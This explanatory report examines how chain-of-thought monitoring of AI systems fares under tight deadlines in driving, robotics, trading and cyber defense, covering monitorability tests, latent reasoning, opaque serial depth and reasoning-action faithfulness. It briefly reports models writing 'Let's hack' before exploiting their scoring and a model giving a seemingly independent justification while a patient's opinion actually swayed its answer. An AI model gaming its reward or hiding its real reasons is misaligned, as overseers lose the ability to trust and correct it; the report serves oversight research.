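# Overseeing AI Where Decisions Are Too Fast for Long Visible Reasoning

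## Visible reasoning, deadlines and why they conflict

Chain-of-thought monitoring is a way of overseeing an artificial intelligence (AI) system by reading the text it writes while it works toward an answer or an action. This text, called visible reasoning or a chain of thought, can show what the system is about to do early enough for a person or a second program to intervene. But writing and reading the text both take time, and some AI systems have very little. A driving system closing on an obstacle may have a second to act, while software that trades shares may have a few millionths of a second. In such cases the visible reasoning shrinks to a phrase or disappears, and whoever is responsible for the system needs another way to oversee it.

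### How a model writes, and why people read its reasoning

A language model is a neural network that continues text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each new token, the network takes in all the text, passes it through a stack of layers and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A sentence of forty tokens takes forty runs, which normally happen one after another because each run needs the token from the previous one.

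As the network runs, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which contain whatever the model has worked out about the text so far. People see them only as long lists of numbers, so interpreting them takes special tools.

Users first got models to reason in text by asking them to think step by step. Developers of reasoning models go further and train them to write at length before answering. They use reinforcement learning, a kind of trial and error that mostly rewards a correct final result and ignores how the reasoning looks. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, among others, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues argued that this is useful. Training pushes signs of bad intent out of a model's answers but puts no such direct pressure on the reasoning, where the intent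 may still appear in plain words. Some models have written "Let's hack" before exploiting flaws in their own scoring. A monitor, usually a second language model, can read such a line and block the action, replace it with a safer one or send the case to a person. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI already does this with its own models.

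There is also a structural argument, which matters a good deal for fast systems. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which information moves through the layers in one direction only. A result from the last layer can reach the first only if the model writes it as a token and reads it on the next run. Text therefore serves as working memory, and any long enough chain of dependent steps has to pass through it. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand this text because models learned to write from human language.

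A model may reason in text because it cannot do the task otherwise, or only because it tends to. The first is a much stronger reason to trust the visible reasoning, because a model that needs the text cannot leave it out, while a tendency can fade with further training. But even need guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears, so the incriminating part may stay in the activations while the visible part looks harmless. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, concludes that reading the reasoning works best against harms that require complex reasoning and will miss harms that do not.

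Fast decisions fall largely into that gap. If a system has to act within 50 milliseconds and each token takes 10, it can write at most five tokens, so anything it does well in that time is done almost entirely without text. The structural argument then offers no assurance, and a monitor has to rely on the model's tendency to mention the right thing in a few words.

### How much reasoning a monitor needs

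Monitorability is the degree to which an observer can predict or detect what a system does from its reasoning or other outputs. It differs from faithfulness, the degree to which stated reasons reflect what produced the action. Guan and colleagues illustrate the difference with long multiplication. A model may leave the step 2 × 2 = 4 out of its written working. The working is then not completely faithful, but a monitor that can do the same step can still follow it without difficulty. Short reasoning can therefore still be useful if the observer can fill in what is missing.

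OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides the most systematic measurements. It introduced 13 evaluations across 24 test environments, and the evaluations fall into three types. In intervention tests, the researchers change something in the task, for instance by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. In process tests, the monitor has to identify the steps the model took to solve a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a math problem that can be solved only with certain theorems. In outcome-property tests, the monitor has to predict whether the model did something the researchers can verify independently, such as cheating on a coding task.

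The score, called g-mean², multiplies two rates:

g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor catches) × (share of harmless cases it correctly leaves alone)

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9). A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work. In intervention tests, the catch rate needs adjusting because a model that received a hint would sometimes have given the hinted answer without it.

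OpenAI found that models that wrote longer reasoning were easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only actions and final outputs, which are all a monitor has when there is no reasoning to read. OpenAI also found that a developer could replace a large model that reasons little with a smaller one that reasons more, reach nearly the same capability and get text that is easier to monitor. Doing so takes more computation and loses a little capability, which the company calls a monitorability tax. The comparison rests on one training run per model and leaves out how long each model takes to finish. A smaller model writes each token faster but has to write more of them, so the result doesn't show that it would meet a deadline.

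A deadline also limits the monitor, which gets less text and less time to examine it. In the same experiments, larger monitors generally did better, and those that reason improved when they reasoned for longer.

The effect of length is easier to see in newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results for Astra, one of the strongest public models, on largely the same tests. On average across them, monitors that read only the reasoning did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Most of the gap came from shorter reasoning that omitted or weakened the evidence, and from more traces that were empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared longer traces of equal length, the gap largely disappeared in three environments but remained in two others. In one of those two, researchers add a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's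 answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

Some influences on a model's answers remain detectable when its reasoning is shortened. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, trained three small open models to reason in fewer tokens, then tested whether a monitor could still spot outside influences on their answers. With reasoning up to 70% shorter, the monitor could still detect when the models had bent an answer toward a user's views, and no score fell by more than 0.08. Misleading cues in medical questions were harder to detect after the heaviest compression, with one model's score falling from 0.87 to 0.62. The drop tracked how much training had shortened a model's reasoning relative to its original length. Absolute length mattered less, as one model wrote longer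 traces than another but scored 0.49 against 0.83.

A plausible reason is that a model can admit an influence in a single sentence, but may need thousands of tokens to explain a diagnosis in full. Training can also fit more information into the same number of tokens. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first shortened the reasoning of an open model, GPT-OSS-120B. Its rating for completeness and readability on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. Further training to make the reasoning more informative about the answer recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens.

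But even the short reasoning in these experiments would take a long time in a moving car. The tightest budget that Lewis-Lim and colleagues set was 512 tokens, which takes about five seconds at 10 milliseconds per token. What survives a cut from thousands of tokens to hundreds may not survive a cut to ten. Astra's empty traces are the better guide to budgets that small, because they leave a monitor that reads only the reasoning with nothing to read.

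### What a model can do with no text at all

Opaque inference is computation that produces an action without readable intermediate steps. It used to be less worrying because a model could not do anything very complicated without writing something down, but that is becoming less true.

One measure of how much a model can do without written reasoning is the time a person typically needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* used a suite of 43 benchmarks to put this at roughly three minutes for GPT-5.5, and found that it had doubled about every year since 2019. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra at 15 to 40 minutes, a rough figure because Astra solved nearly everything in the suite. The same researchers' median forecast had been that models could pass seven minutes by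 2028.

OpenAI has no current plans to offer Astra with reasoning switched off, but it expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more capable. Its paper *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without text to better text prediction and to some architectural changes. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, reports that researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, who test leading models before release, have seen many of the properties that support monitoring weaken, some faster than they had anticipated.

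Fast systems can now make more skilled decisions within a deadline. The drawback is that a quick decision is no longer necessarily simple, and the complicated part leaves no text behind.

### What a deadline does to the reasoning

Latency is the time from receiving an input to having an action ready. The deadline is the latest moment at which that action is still useful or safe. The critical path consists of the steps that must finish before the system can act. If the model must write out its reasoning and a monitor must approve it before the system acts, both the writing and the review are on the critical path. Text that the system writes during or after the action does not delay the action, but a monitor cannot use that text to stop it.

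In an illustrative case with invented round numbers, a driving model generates a token every 10 milliseconds and writes a 40-token sentence before it brakes, a delay of 400 milliseconds. A car traveling at 30 meters per second (108 kilometers per hour) covers 12 meters in that time. If it brakes at 7 meters per second squared, a reasonable figure on a dry road, it needs about 64 meters to stop. If an obstacle stands at that distance, the car stops just short of it by braking at once, but hits it at about 13 meters per second (47 kilometers per hour) if the model writes the sentence first. With a monitor that took another 200 milliseconds to check the sentence, the car would travel 6 more meters before braking.

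More generally, if the deadline is D, each token takes t, and everything else on the critical path (sensing, checking, moving the brakes) takes r, the system can write at most (D − r) / t tokens. Faster hardware raises this limit by lowering t. Every additional check lowers it by raising r, so more thorough monitoring leaves less time for the reasoning being monitored.

Actual driving models can be far slower than the invented one. Many recent designs are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take in camera images and instructions and output movements, sometimes with text. Robots use them too, often computing a short sequence of movements in one call and then carrying it out. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought*, a survey by Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), includes a comparison on a driving benchmark. A model that wrote out its reasoning took 6.58 seconds, while a version that kept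 the intermediate steps in its internal numbers took 4.46 seconds and had a slightly better planning score. At 30 meters per second, a car would travel 197 and 134 meters in those times. These are research models, and even the faster one is too slow to react to a pedestrian. Designers are tempted to drop the text because doing so saves time without lowering the score, but it also removes the part that a person could read. Tang and colleagues also note that the car's own movement changes what it sees next, so reasoning that arrives late may describe a scene that no longer exists.

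### Who sets the deadline

Deadlines come from different places, and it matters which, because some can move.

A physical deadline depends on distance, speed and mass, as when the car approaches the obstacle or a robot arm is about to hit a person's hand. Engineers can work out such deadlines in advance, and the system can often gain time by slowing down. At half the speed, the car travels 6 meters instead of 12 while the system generates the 40-token sentence, and its braking distance falls to a quarter. Few forms of oversight are easier than slowing down. Doing nothing is rarely safe, however, because a car keeps moving while it waits for approval.

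Rivals set competitive deadlines, which tighten whenever one of them buys faster equipment. When a price changes on one exchange, the first trader to react gets the profit and the runner-up may get nothing. Missing the deadline usually costs a firm money and harms nobody, so a firm that wants more time to check its system can often get it by giving up some business. The main exception is when the firm already has an offer in the market at an outdated price, which a faster rival can take before the firm withdraws it. Trading too fast to oversee is therefore largely a commercial choice, and exchanges or regulators can change the rules for everyone. Some exchanges already deliberately impose tiny delays.

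An adversarial deadline comes from an opponent who wants the defender to be late. An intruder in a computer network spreads from machine to machine, and the damage grows as it spreads, so there may be no single moment after which action is useless. Unlike a wall in the path of a braking car, an opponent can also watch how the defense reacts and exploit a hasty response. If software cuts off any machine that looks infected, an intruder can make healthy machines look infected so that the defender shuts down its own network.

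The time scales differ greatly. The figures below are rough orders of magnitude, and individual systems vary widely. The last column is again based on an assumed 10 milliseconds per token.

| Field | Event that sets the pace | Typical time scale | Tokens that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | Reacting to a price change before rivals do | 10 microseconds | 0 |
| Robot control | One correction to a motor | 1 millisecond | 0 |
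| Driving | One update of the planned path | 100 milliseconds | 10 |
| Cyber defense | A fast intruder's move to a second machine | 1 minute | 6,000 |

Cyber defense leaves time for a model to write out a good deal of reasoning. A second program could read 6,000 tokens in time to act on them, but a person who had to be woken first could not. In the fastest trading and in motor control, no language model of this speed can make each decision in time. It can still choose a strategy or a goal every few seconds or minutes while simpler software carries it out. The model's reasoning about those choices may be long and readable, but while it will show why a robot reached for a cup, it may not show why the arm jerked on the way.

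### When oversight can act

If nobody can read the reasoning in time, the remaining options differ mainly in when they are applied. *Loss of Oversight*, a study by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that draws on 25 expert interviews, divides oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterward. For fast systems, it helps to apply the same division to each decision. For example, a limit on order size that a trading firm sets at nine in the morning comes before every order it governs, even though the system has been in use for years.

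Oversight before the decision includes limits on the system, responses that people authorize in advance, and testing. It has no deadline, so people can argue over it for weeks. Its weakness is that someone has to foresee the situations the system will face.

Oversight during the decision must either fit within the latency budget or run in parallel and be fast enough to interrupt. A small program that reads a model's activations may be fast enough, and so may a simple backup controller that takes over when the main one leaves its safe range. A person with a stop button can react in time only when the danger builds slowly enough. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes monitoring as a trigger for automated safeguards or human review. At these speeds, automated safeguards have to handle most cases.

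People reviewing records after a decision have no such deadline, but they cannot undo a collision or a trade. Their review is most valuable when a system makes thousands of small decisions, none ruinous alone, and people can correct the system between them. Later review can also recover some of the insight into a model's reasoning that was lost to the deadline. OpenAI asked models follow-up questions after they had answered, such as whether they had meaningfully used a hint, with the original exchange still in context. The results are preliminary, but the questions made the models easier to monitor, especially where the original reasoning effort had been low. The models' new reasoning in response to the questions was more revealing than their answers.

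## How fast systems shorten, hide or drop their reasoning

A tight deadline can seem to make an AI system opaque by necessity. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system has to act by a deadline.
2. Writing out reasoning that is long enough to check takes longer than the deadline allows.
3. A monitor has to read the reasoning before the system acts.
4. Therefore nobody can use the reasoning to stop a bad action.

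The argument holds for software that trades shares within 10 microseconds. In cars and robots, where language models now work close to their deadlines, engineers have found ways around each of its premises. But they were mostly trying to make the systems faster, and some of their designs give an overseer less reasoning to read than the deadline allowed.

### Fitting the text into the time available

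Whether checkable reasoning takes too long depends on how much text a check needs, and in driving a few words may be enough. *XCoT-VLA* (2026), a paper from the Chinese carmaker XPeng, describes the company's model that writes two to six labels from a fixed list instead of sentences. Before turning right near a pedestrian, it might write RIGHT_TURN_PREPARE, DECELERATE and HAZARD_YIELD. A second part of the network then takes those labels as input and computes the car's path.

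XPeng estimates how long the writing takes on an H100, an NVIDIA chip for data centers. Six labels take 39 to 66 milliseconds, depending on how much input the model has to process first, while an 80-token explanation takes 279 to 307. The planner updates 12 times a second, or every 83 milliseconds. At 3.25 milliseconds per token, 11 to 19 tokens would fit in that time after the input is processed. The estimate leaves out processing the camera data beforehand and finishing the path afterward, and a car carries a less powerful chip.

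The labels did not make the planning worse. When XPeng compared predicted lane changes with recorded ones, the sideways error after six seconds averaged 1.62 meters without reasoning, 0.77 with long explanations and 0.65 with labels.

Labels are also quick to check. A simple program, without a second language model, could confirm that RED_LIGHT_HOLD appears whenever a separate detector reports a red light. But the labels give only the decision and the general type of reason, not the evidence. HAZARD_YIELD does not identify the hazard, and a danger that the engineers made no label for cannot appear.

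A model can also save time by writing out its reasoning only when the situation calls for it. NVIDIA's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026) presents Alpamayo 2 Edge, a driving model that is small by current standards, with 2 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training). It writes a short causal explanation in scenes that need one and skips it on routine stretches. The model takes 160 to 190 milliseconds to get from camera image to planned path on a computer that NVIDIA designed for cars. A car moving at 30 meters per second covers about 5 to 6 meters in that time.

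When such a model writes nothing, an overseer cannot tell whether the road was clear or the model missed a child behind a parked van. Somebody therefore has to check the decision to skip the text separately, for instance by having the model explain a random sample of supposedly routine scenes afterward. Skipping text also reduces the average delay more than the longest delay. A deadline has to hold in the worst case, and the scenes that need an explanation often leave the least time to write one.

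Engineers can also keep the full text and produce it faster. The usual technique, speculative decoding, pairs the main model with a small draft model and works in rounds:

1. The draft model guesses the next several tokens, for example 16.
2. The main model checks all the guesses in a single run. It has to generate unknown tokens one at a time, but it can evaluate many proposed tokens at once.
3. The software keeps the guesses up to the first mismatch, adds the main model's own token at that point and starts the next round.

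If the main model always picks its most probable token, the result is exactly the text it would have written alone.

Dinh, Khan and Salim (2026), in *Reasoning-aware Speculative Decoding for Efficient Vision-Language-Action Models in Autonomous Driving*, applied this to Alpamayo-R1, an earlier and larger NVIDIA model that writes 15 to 20 tokens before each path. They calculate the gain as

speedup = L / (1 + c)

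where L is the average number of tokens gained per round and c is the cost of drafting relative to one run of the main model. One of their draft models gains 4.67 tokens per round at a cost of 0.18, which makes the writing about four times faster. The main model alone produces 34 tokens per second, so a 17-token explanation would take about 125 milliseconds instead of 500. These figures come from the formula and from separate timings of the parts, and a complete system might gain less.

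The gain also shrinks in unusual scenes. The draft model relies mainly on the car's recent motion, which is enough to predict routine opening words. Dinh and colleagues found that about 80% of its guesses were right for those words, but only about 50% were right around the verbs that commit the car to an action, such as "yielding". If every guess failed, each round would produce a single token and the text would take 18% longer than with no draft model. Even so, speculative decoding is the best of these techniques for oversight, because it usually shortens the wait without removing any information a monitor had before.

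### Moving the steps out of language

Some designers think driving takes intermediate steps but see no need to put them into words. In latent reasoning, the model's next input is not a token but a vector, a list of numbers computed from its activations. A vector can hold much more information than a token, but nobody can look up what it means.

Tan, Chitta and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought World Modeling for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, built LCDrive, a model of this kind. It starts from a summary of the surrounding traffic and proposes one second of movement, written as ten action tokens. Next it predicts, in two vectors, where the other road users will be after that second. It repeats these steps until it has covered five seconds, then works through another alternative in the same way. Finally it plans the actual path with both alternatives as input.

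That makes (10 + 2) × 5 × 2 = 120 tokens, while the text-reasoning model in the comparison uses 72 on average, so the standard version of LCDrive isn't obviously faster. Versions with 24 or 48 tokens also beat a model without reasoning, but only in tests that supplied the true positions of surrounding traffic. Tan and colleagues give no times in milliseconds.

The two formats were about equally accurate. The planned path missed the recorded one by an average of 1.76 meters without reasoning, 1.65 with text and 1.63 with LCDrive. Text had the lower error in 9 of 15 types of scene, although the paper describes LCDrive as better in all of them. When another car cut in, for example, the error was 1.88 meters with text and 2.39 with LCDrive. The text model had also trained on at least ten times as much data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the format.

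People can still read part of LCDrive's reasoning. The proposed movements use the same tokens as the final path, so engineers can draw both alternatives on a map. They cannot easily recover the model's predictions about other road users. If the car pulled out in front of a van, engineers could see that the model had proposed the maneuver, but could not easily tell whether it had predicted that the van would brake.

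Safety can be a reason to leave text out. In *LaST-VLA*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that a planner may follow a flawed description of the scene and disregard what the camera shows. Their model, from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Xiaomi, reasons in vectors trained to match the internal features of two other networks, one that models how video scenes change and one that reconstructs three-dimensional geometry. They found that training was unstable without these features as targets. The targets may also help people monitor the model's internal activity, because engineers know roughly what each group of vectors should contain.

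None of these results shows that a deadline forces designers to stop using words. XPeng's labels are still readable, and they meet an 83-millisecond deadline, at least on a fast chip.

### A slow planner beside a fast controller

A robot can choose its goals far less often than it corrects its motors, so it has more than one deadline, contrary to the first premise. In many designs, a large vision-language model therefore looks at the scene occasionally and sets a goal, while a smaller, faster controller uses the latest goal and fresh sensor readings to move the motors.

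Running a robot's large model at a lower rate than its controller is attractive because writing out reasoning is slow. *TacitVLA* (Lu, You and colleagues, 2026) cites robot models that act 0.3 to 0.5 times a second when they write out their reasoning before each movement, and 3 to 4 times a second when they do not. It lists a design by Figure AI, a maker of humanoid robots, among those that run the large model at the lower rate.

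One of their own tests, on a simulated robot arm, shows how much time a similar division of work can free up. The model issues 32 target positions for the arm's joints, and a conventional motion planner moves the arm from one to the next within limits on speed and acceleration. The movement takes 7 to 11 seconds on average, depending on the task. The model needs only about a tenth of a second to name its next subtask, so a second program would have ample time to read the name and stop the arm, and an attentive person might too.

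A monitor can read an instruction such as "pick up the red cube", but some planners pass the controller a vector instead, and then splitting the planner from the controller saves time without helping an overseer. The controller may also still be following an instruction that fitted the scene a second ago but no longer does. Engineers still need fixed limits or a backup controller for the controller's own rapid corrections.

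### Reasoning in training but not before acting

Most of the designs so far assume that reasoning helps only if the model does it before acting. In October 2026, Lu and colleagues tested whether learning to reason in training is enough.

Written reasoning can be used in three ways. In training, the model learns to predict it, which changes how the model represents a scene. In long tasks, it can serve as a memory of what the robot has already done. Just before an action, it can be an input to the part of the model that computes the movement, and only this use delays the action.

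The researchers trained three versions of the same model to separate these effects. Each has a large network, the backbone, that processes images and text, and a smaller one, the action expert, that computes movements. The No Reasoning version never learned to write reasoning. The Explicit Reasoning version writes its reasoning and then acts on it. TacitVLA learned from the same text as Explicit Reasoning, but its action expert has no access to the reasoning for the current action.

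Explicit Reasoning and TacitVLA differ in their attention mask. In a transformer, each position in a sequence gathers information from other positions through attention, and the mask sets which positions each one may draw on. The training sequence consists of the context (instructions, camera images and the robot's or car's state), the reasoning and the action. In Explicit Reasoning, the action positions may draw on both the context and the reasoning. TacitVLA stops the action positions from drawing on the reasoning and leaves everything else the same. The reasoning can then influence the current action only through what the backbone learned in training.

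The action expert may perform nearly as well without the reasoning text. A deployed model generates its reasoning from the same context the action expert already receives, so the text adds computation but no new information.

Lu and colleagues compared the three versions on four simulation benchmarks. The table gives success rates for the robot benchmarks, an overall scene score for driving, and latency in milliseconds.

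| Benchmark | Task | No Reasoning | Explicit Reasoning | TacitVLA | Latency, Explicit Reasoning | Latency, TacitVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMME | Counting repeated actions or events | 79.2% | 81.5% | 82.7% | 220 | 127 |
| RMBench | Long tasks that need memory | 60.4% | 77.0% | 77.5% | 236–294 | 169–171 |
| LIBERO-Plus | Handling objects under changed conditions | 67.6% | 73.5% | 72.9% | 497 | 147 |
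| PhysicalAI-AV | Driving | 46.4% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 269 | 127 |

Training the model to reason improved its scores on all four tasks, but having it act on the written reasoning added almost nothing to the total scores. On the driving and object-handling tasks, where the model does not need the text as memory, reasoning took 53% to 70% of the time per call. Dropping it cut latency by a factor of up to 3.4.

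The model still has to write text on the memory tasks. In one RMBench task, a robot must press buttons a set number of times, and the current image does not show how many presses the robot has made. Both reasoning versions keep a running list of subtasks and take it as input in later calls. TacitVLA computes the movement first and adds to the list while the robot is moving.

Let T_action be the time needed to compute a movement, T_reason the time needed for the reasoning, and T_exec the time the robot takes to carry out the movement. The latencies are then:

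Explicit Reasoning: T_action + T_reason

TacitVLA: T_action + max(0, T_reason − T_exec)

On the RoboMME counting tasks, the three times are 127, 93 and 800 milliseconds. Explicit Reasoning takes 127 + 93 = 220 milliseconds. TacitVLA takes 127 because it finishes writing long before the movement ends, so the writing adds no delay. If a longer entry took 900 milliseconds to write, Explicit Reasoning would take 1,027 milliseconds and TacitVLA would take 227, because TacitVLA's next call would have to wait for the last 100 milliseconds of writing.

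This schedule also means that a monitor can sometimes read the reasoning after the system has started to act. TacitVLA's text is complete 93 milliseconds into an 800-millisecond movement, so a fast monitor would have about 700 milliseconds to read it and stop the rest of the movement. That helps with an arm that can stop halfway, but not with a trade, which is complete at once.

The text affects later movements but not the one already under way. On the button task, No Reasoning succeeded in 7.7% of attempts and TacitVLA in 74.3%. Both the list and the training on reasoning contribute to that gap, but the count exists only in the list, so an overseer who reads the list learns something about what the robot will do next. However, the list records only what the robot attempted, so a failed grasp leaves the same entry as a successful one.

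Similar overall scores also hide some differences. On LIBERO-Plus tasks with a moved camera, Explicit Reasoning succeeded 51.5% of the time, while TacitVLA succeeded 42.2%, close to No Reasoning's 41.0%. On tasks with degraded sensor images, TacitVLA did better, at 60.0% against 51.1% for Explicit Reasoning. In driving, Explicit Reasoning caused a collision in 5.5% of scenes, TacitVLA in 6.7% and No Reasoning in 6.9%. Only one driving model of each kind was trained, so that gap may be chance. But a carmaker would want to rule out a real difference in crashes before relying on similar overall scores to justify removing the text.

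Removing the reasoning text did not solve the timing problem in driving either. TacitVLA takes 127 milliseconds to produce a new path, but the simulator requires one every 100 milliseconds.

### If the written reasoning brings no gain

When written reasoning improves performance, developers have a commercial reason to keep it, and overseers benefit without adding any burden. TacitVLA weakens that reason. If a robot maker finds the same result, producing text before each action becomes a burden it accepts only for oversight, similar to the monitorability tax that OpenAI described for language models.

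A regulator could require a running explanation without making a car react later. TacitVLA can still write its reasoning while the car or robot carries out the action, which uses computing power but adds no delay as long as the writing finishes in time. Lu and colleagues suggest this for safety-critical uses such as driving, but leave it to future work.

But such an explanation would be weaker evidence, because TacitVLA's current action would be the same whatever the text said, whereas the action expert in Explicit Reasoning at least has access to the text. This removes the danger Luo and colleagues describe, that a bad description could lead the car astray, but it also means a wrong explanation could go unnoticed because the driving would look normal. The text and the action still come from the same internal picture of the scene, so they may often agree. The next section, on faithfulness,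 covers how often they do.

The tasks may also be too simple to settle whether actions need written reasoning. Many of the robot instructions are about as simple as putting a can of soup in a basket, and a typical driving explanation is a single sentence about keeping distance from the car ahead. Both reasoning versions failed in the same way in the examples Lu and colleagues show, such as carrying an object without ever placing it, and more reasoning would probably not have fixed that. Under the structural argument for visible reasoning, we should expect no gain on tasks like these because they take few dependent steps.

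A better test would require many steps of reasoning within a single call, such as working out the order in which to unload a tightly packed truck so that nothing falls. Written reasoning might well matter there. The result seems more likely to carry over to split-second decisions, because people make them by reflex and few require many steps. Models can also do more each year without writing anything down, so the range of tasks that count as simple is growing.

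### Measuring how much can go unwritten

Opaque serial depth is an upper limit on the length of the chain of steps a system can complete without writing anything readable. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define it by breaking a network's computation into simple operations, each on one or two numbers. Operations that do not depend on each other can run at the same time, so the depth is the length of the longest chain in which each operation needs the previous result. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because four additions can run at once, then two, then one. The count restarts whenever the computation passes through something people can read, such as a token of text.

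Finding the exact minimum is normally impractical, so the Google DeepMind researchers calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model they examined to 11,662 for the largest. Their software calculates a bound in seconds, but the result is about 28% higher than the bound they calculate by hand.

For a standard transformer, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, give an approximate formula:

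depth ≈ L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the number of activations per position and S the length of the sequence, with the logarithms rounded up. The backbone of TacitVLA's driving version has 28 layers and 2,048 activations per position. With an assumed sequence of 4,096 positions, its depth is 28 × (44 + 12 + 17) = 2,044. If the backbone reasons in text, its depth stays at 2,044 however much it writes, because the count restarts at each token. Ten steps of latent reasoning would raise the depth to about 20,000. Among open models that reason in text, Sheffield and colleagues found none with a depth above 17,000, even though those models are far larger than TacitVLA's backbone.

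*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) studies a Google model that drafts many tokens at once and refines them in up to 48 rounds. Its depth is 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model if people can read the intermediate drafts, and up to roughly 48 times if they cannot, though the model usually stops after 12 to 16 rounds. The same question of readability arises for TacitVLA's action expert, which refines a path in ten rounds.

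Depth doesn't reliably show whether a fast system skips its written reasoning. It measures how much reasoning could go unwritten, so it rises steeply with latent reasoning but barely changes when a developer trains a model to skip the text. TacitVLA and Explicit Reasoning, for example, have practically the same depth, although only TacitVLA acts without waiting for its reasoning. Under Sheffield and colleagues' definition, training a model to do several reasoning steps in one run also adds no depth.

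Its advantage is that a developer can calculate it from the design before training begins. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on AI companies to report it regularly, including for internal prototypes. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, if necessary by interviewing employees so that the company doesn't have to reveal the design. Companies would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability.

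Companies now disclose much vaguer information. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its leading models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues note that Astra could still be two or three times as deep as the models just before it.

The proposal applies only to general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models were six months earlier. It does not cover a driving model with 2 billion parameters or a specialized trading system. The companies that build the fastest systems would therefore have to report the figure only if road-safety or financial regulators asked for it.

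## Whether short stated reasons explain what the system does

A driving model comes up behind a truck and writes, "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane." It then plans a path. There are four separate things an overseer might want to know about that sentence:

- It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing.
- It is accurate if a stopped truck really does block the left side of the lane.
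- It agrees with the action if the planned path moves right.
- It is faithful if the truck is the reason the path moves right.

A sentence can be plausible, accurate and consistent with the car's path without being faithful to how the model chose that path. Perhaps the car was already drifting right and the model continued that motion. An overseer who relied on the explanation that the car moved right because of a truck would then wrongly expect it to stay in the middle of the lane when there is no truck.

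A sentence that says the car is avoiding a truck can state the real reason even if the driving model doesn't use the sentence to compute the path. The model may compute the path partly from the sentence, or it may compute both from the same internal representation of the scene, as TacitVLA does. Correcting a wrong sentence changes the path only in the first case.

A model's design often doesn't show whether its stated reasons explain what it does. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes how the part of NVIDIA's Alpamayo models that computes the car's path uses the camera images, the car's recent motion and the prompt as well as the written reasoning. The path could follow that reasoning fully, partly or not at all, so researchers have to find out by experiment.

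### Changing the words and watching the path

Researchers at KAIST, a South Korean university, ran such an experiment on four driving models. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, had each model write its reasoning and plan a path. They then gave it an edited version of its own text with the same images and had it plan again. Some edits changed the decision, for instance from "nudge right" to "nudge left". Others deleted the text or replaced it with dots. A model may react to any change in wording, so the researchers also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

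effect = (shift after the edit) − (shift after a paraphrase)

The shift is the average distance between the new path and the original one. For scale, the researchers also measured the shift when they blanked the cameras.

Alpamayo 1.5, the successor to Alpamayo-R1, responded to the meaning of the text. Changing the decision stated in the text moved the model's path 0.64 meters more than paraphrasing did, or 19.46% of the shift from blanking the cameras. Deleting the text had almost no more effect than paraphrasing it. This suggests that the model can largely do without a correct sentence, but that a wrong one moves it off course.

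By contrast, removing the text or replacing it with dots affected two research models, AutoVLA and ORION, more than changing its meaning did. The table gives the effects in meters. AutoVLA and ORION drove different scenes from the Alpamayo models, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

| Model | Decision rewritten | Text deleted | Path went the stated way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.64 | under 0.01 | 71 of 155 scenes |
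| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 59 of 121 scenes |
| AutoVLA | 0.20 | 0.45 | 187 of 202 scenes |
| ORION | −0.02 | 0.18 | too few scenes |

The last column shows how often a path ended on the side the model had named when the researchers left the text unchanged. Alpamayo 1.5 did no better than chance. AutoVLA's path matched its text 93% of the time, although the path depended much less on what the text meant. This may be because AutoVLA also receives driving instructions, which could determine both its text and its path. A person reading its text could usually tell which way the car was about to go, but could not count on redirecting the car by correcting the text.

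For three of the models, the researchers also edited the images to erase an object the model had named, then ran the model again. The new reasoning never treated the erased object as still there, so the text does respond to what the cameras show, but the planned path did not always change with the text. The truck sentence comes from one of these scenes. With the truck erased, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would nudge left because a vehicle was entering from the right, but it planned almost the same path as before, so the truck can't have been much of a reason for that path. Manalu and colleagues do not report how often the path stayed almost the same when the reasoning changed.

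### Why another study found the reasoning causal

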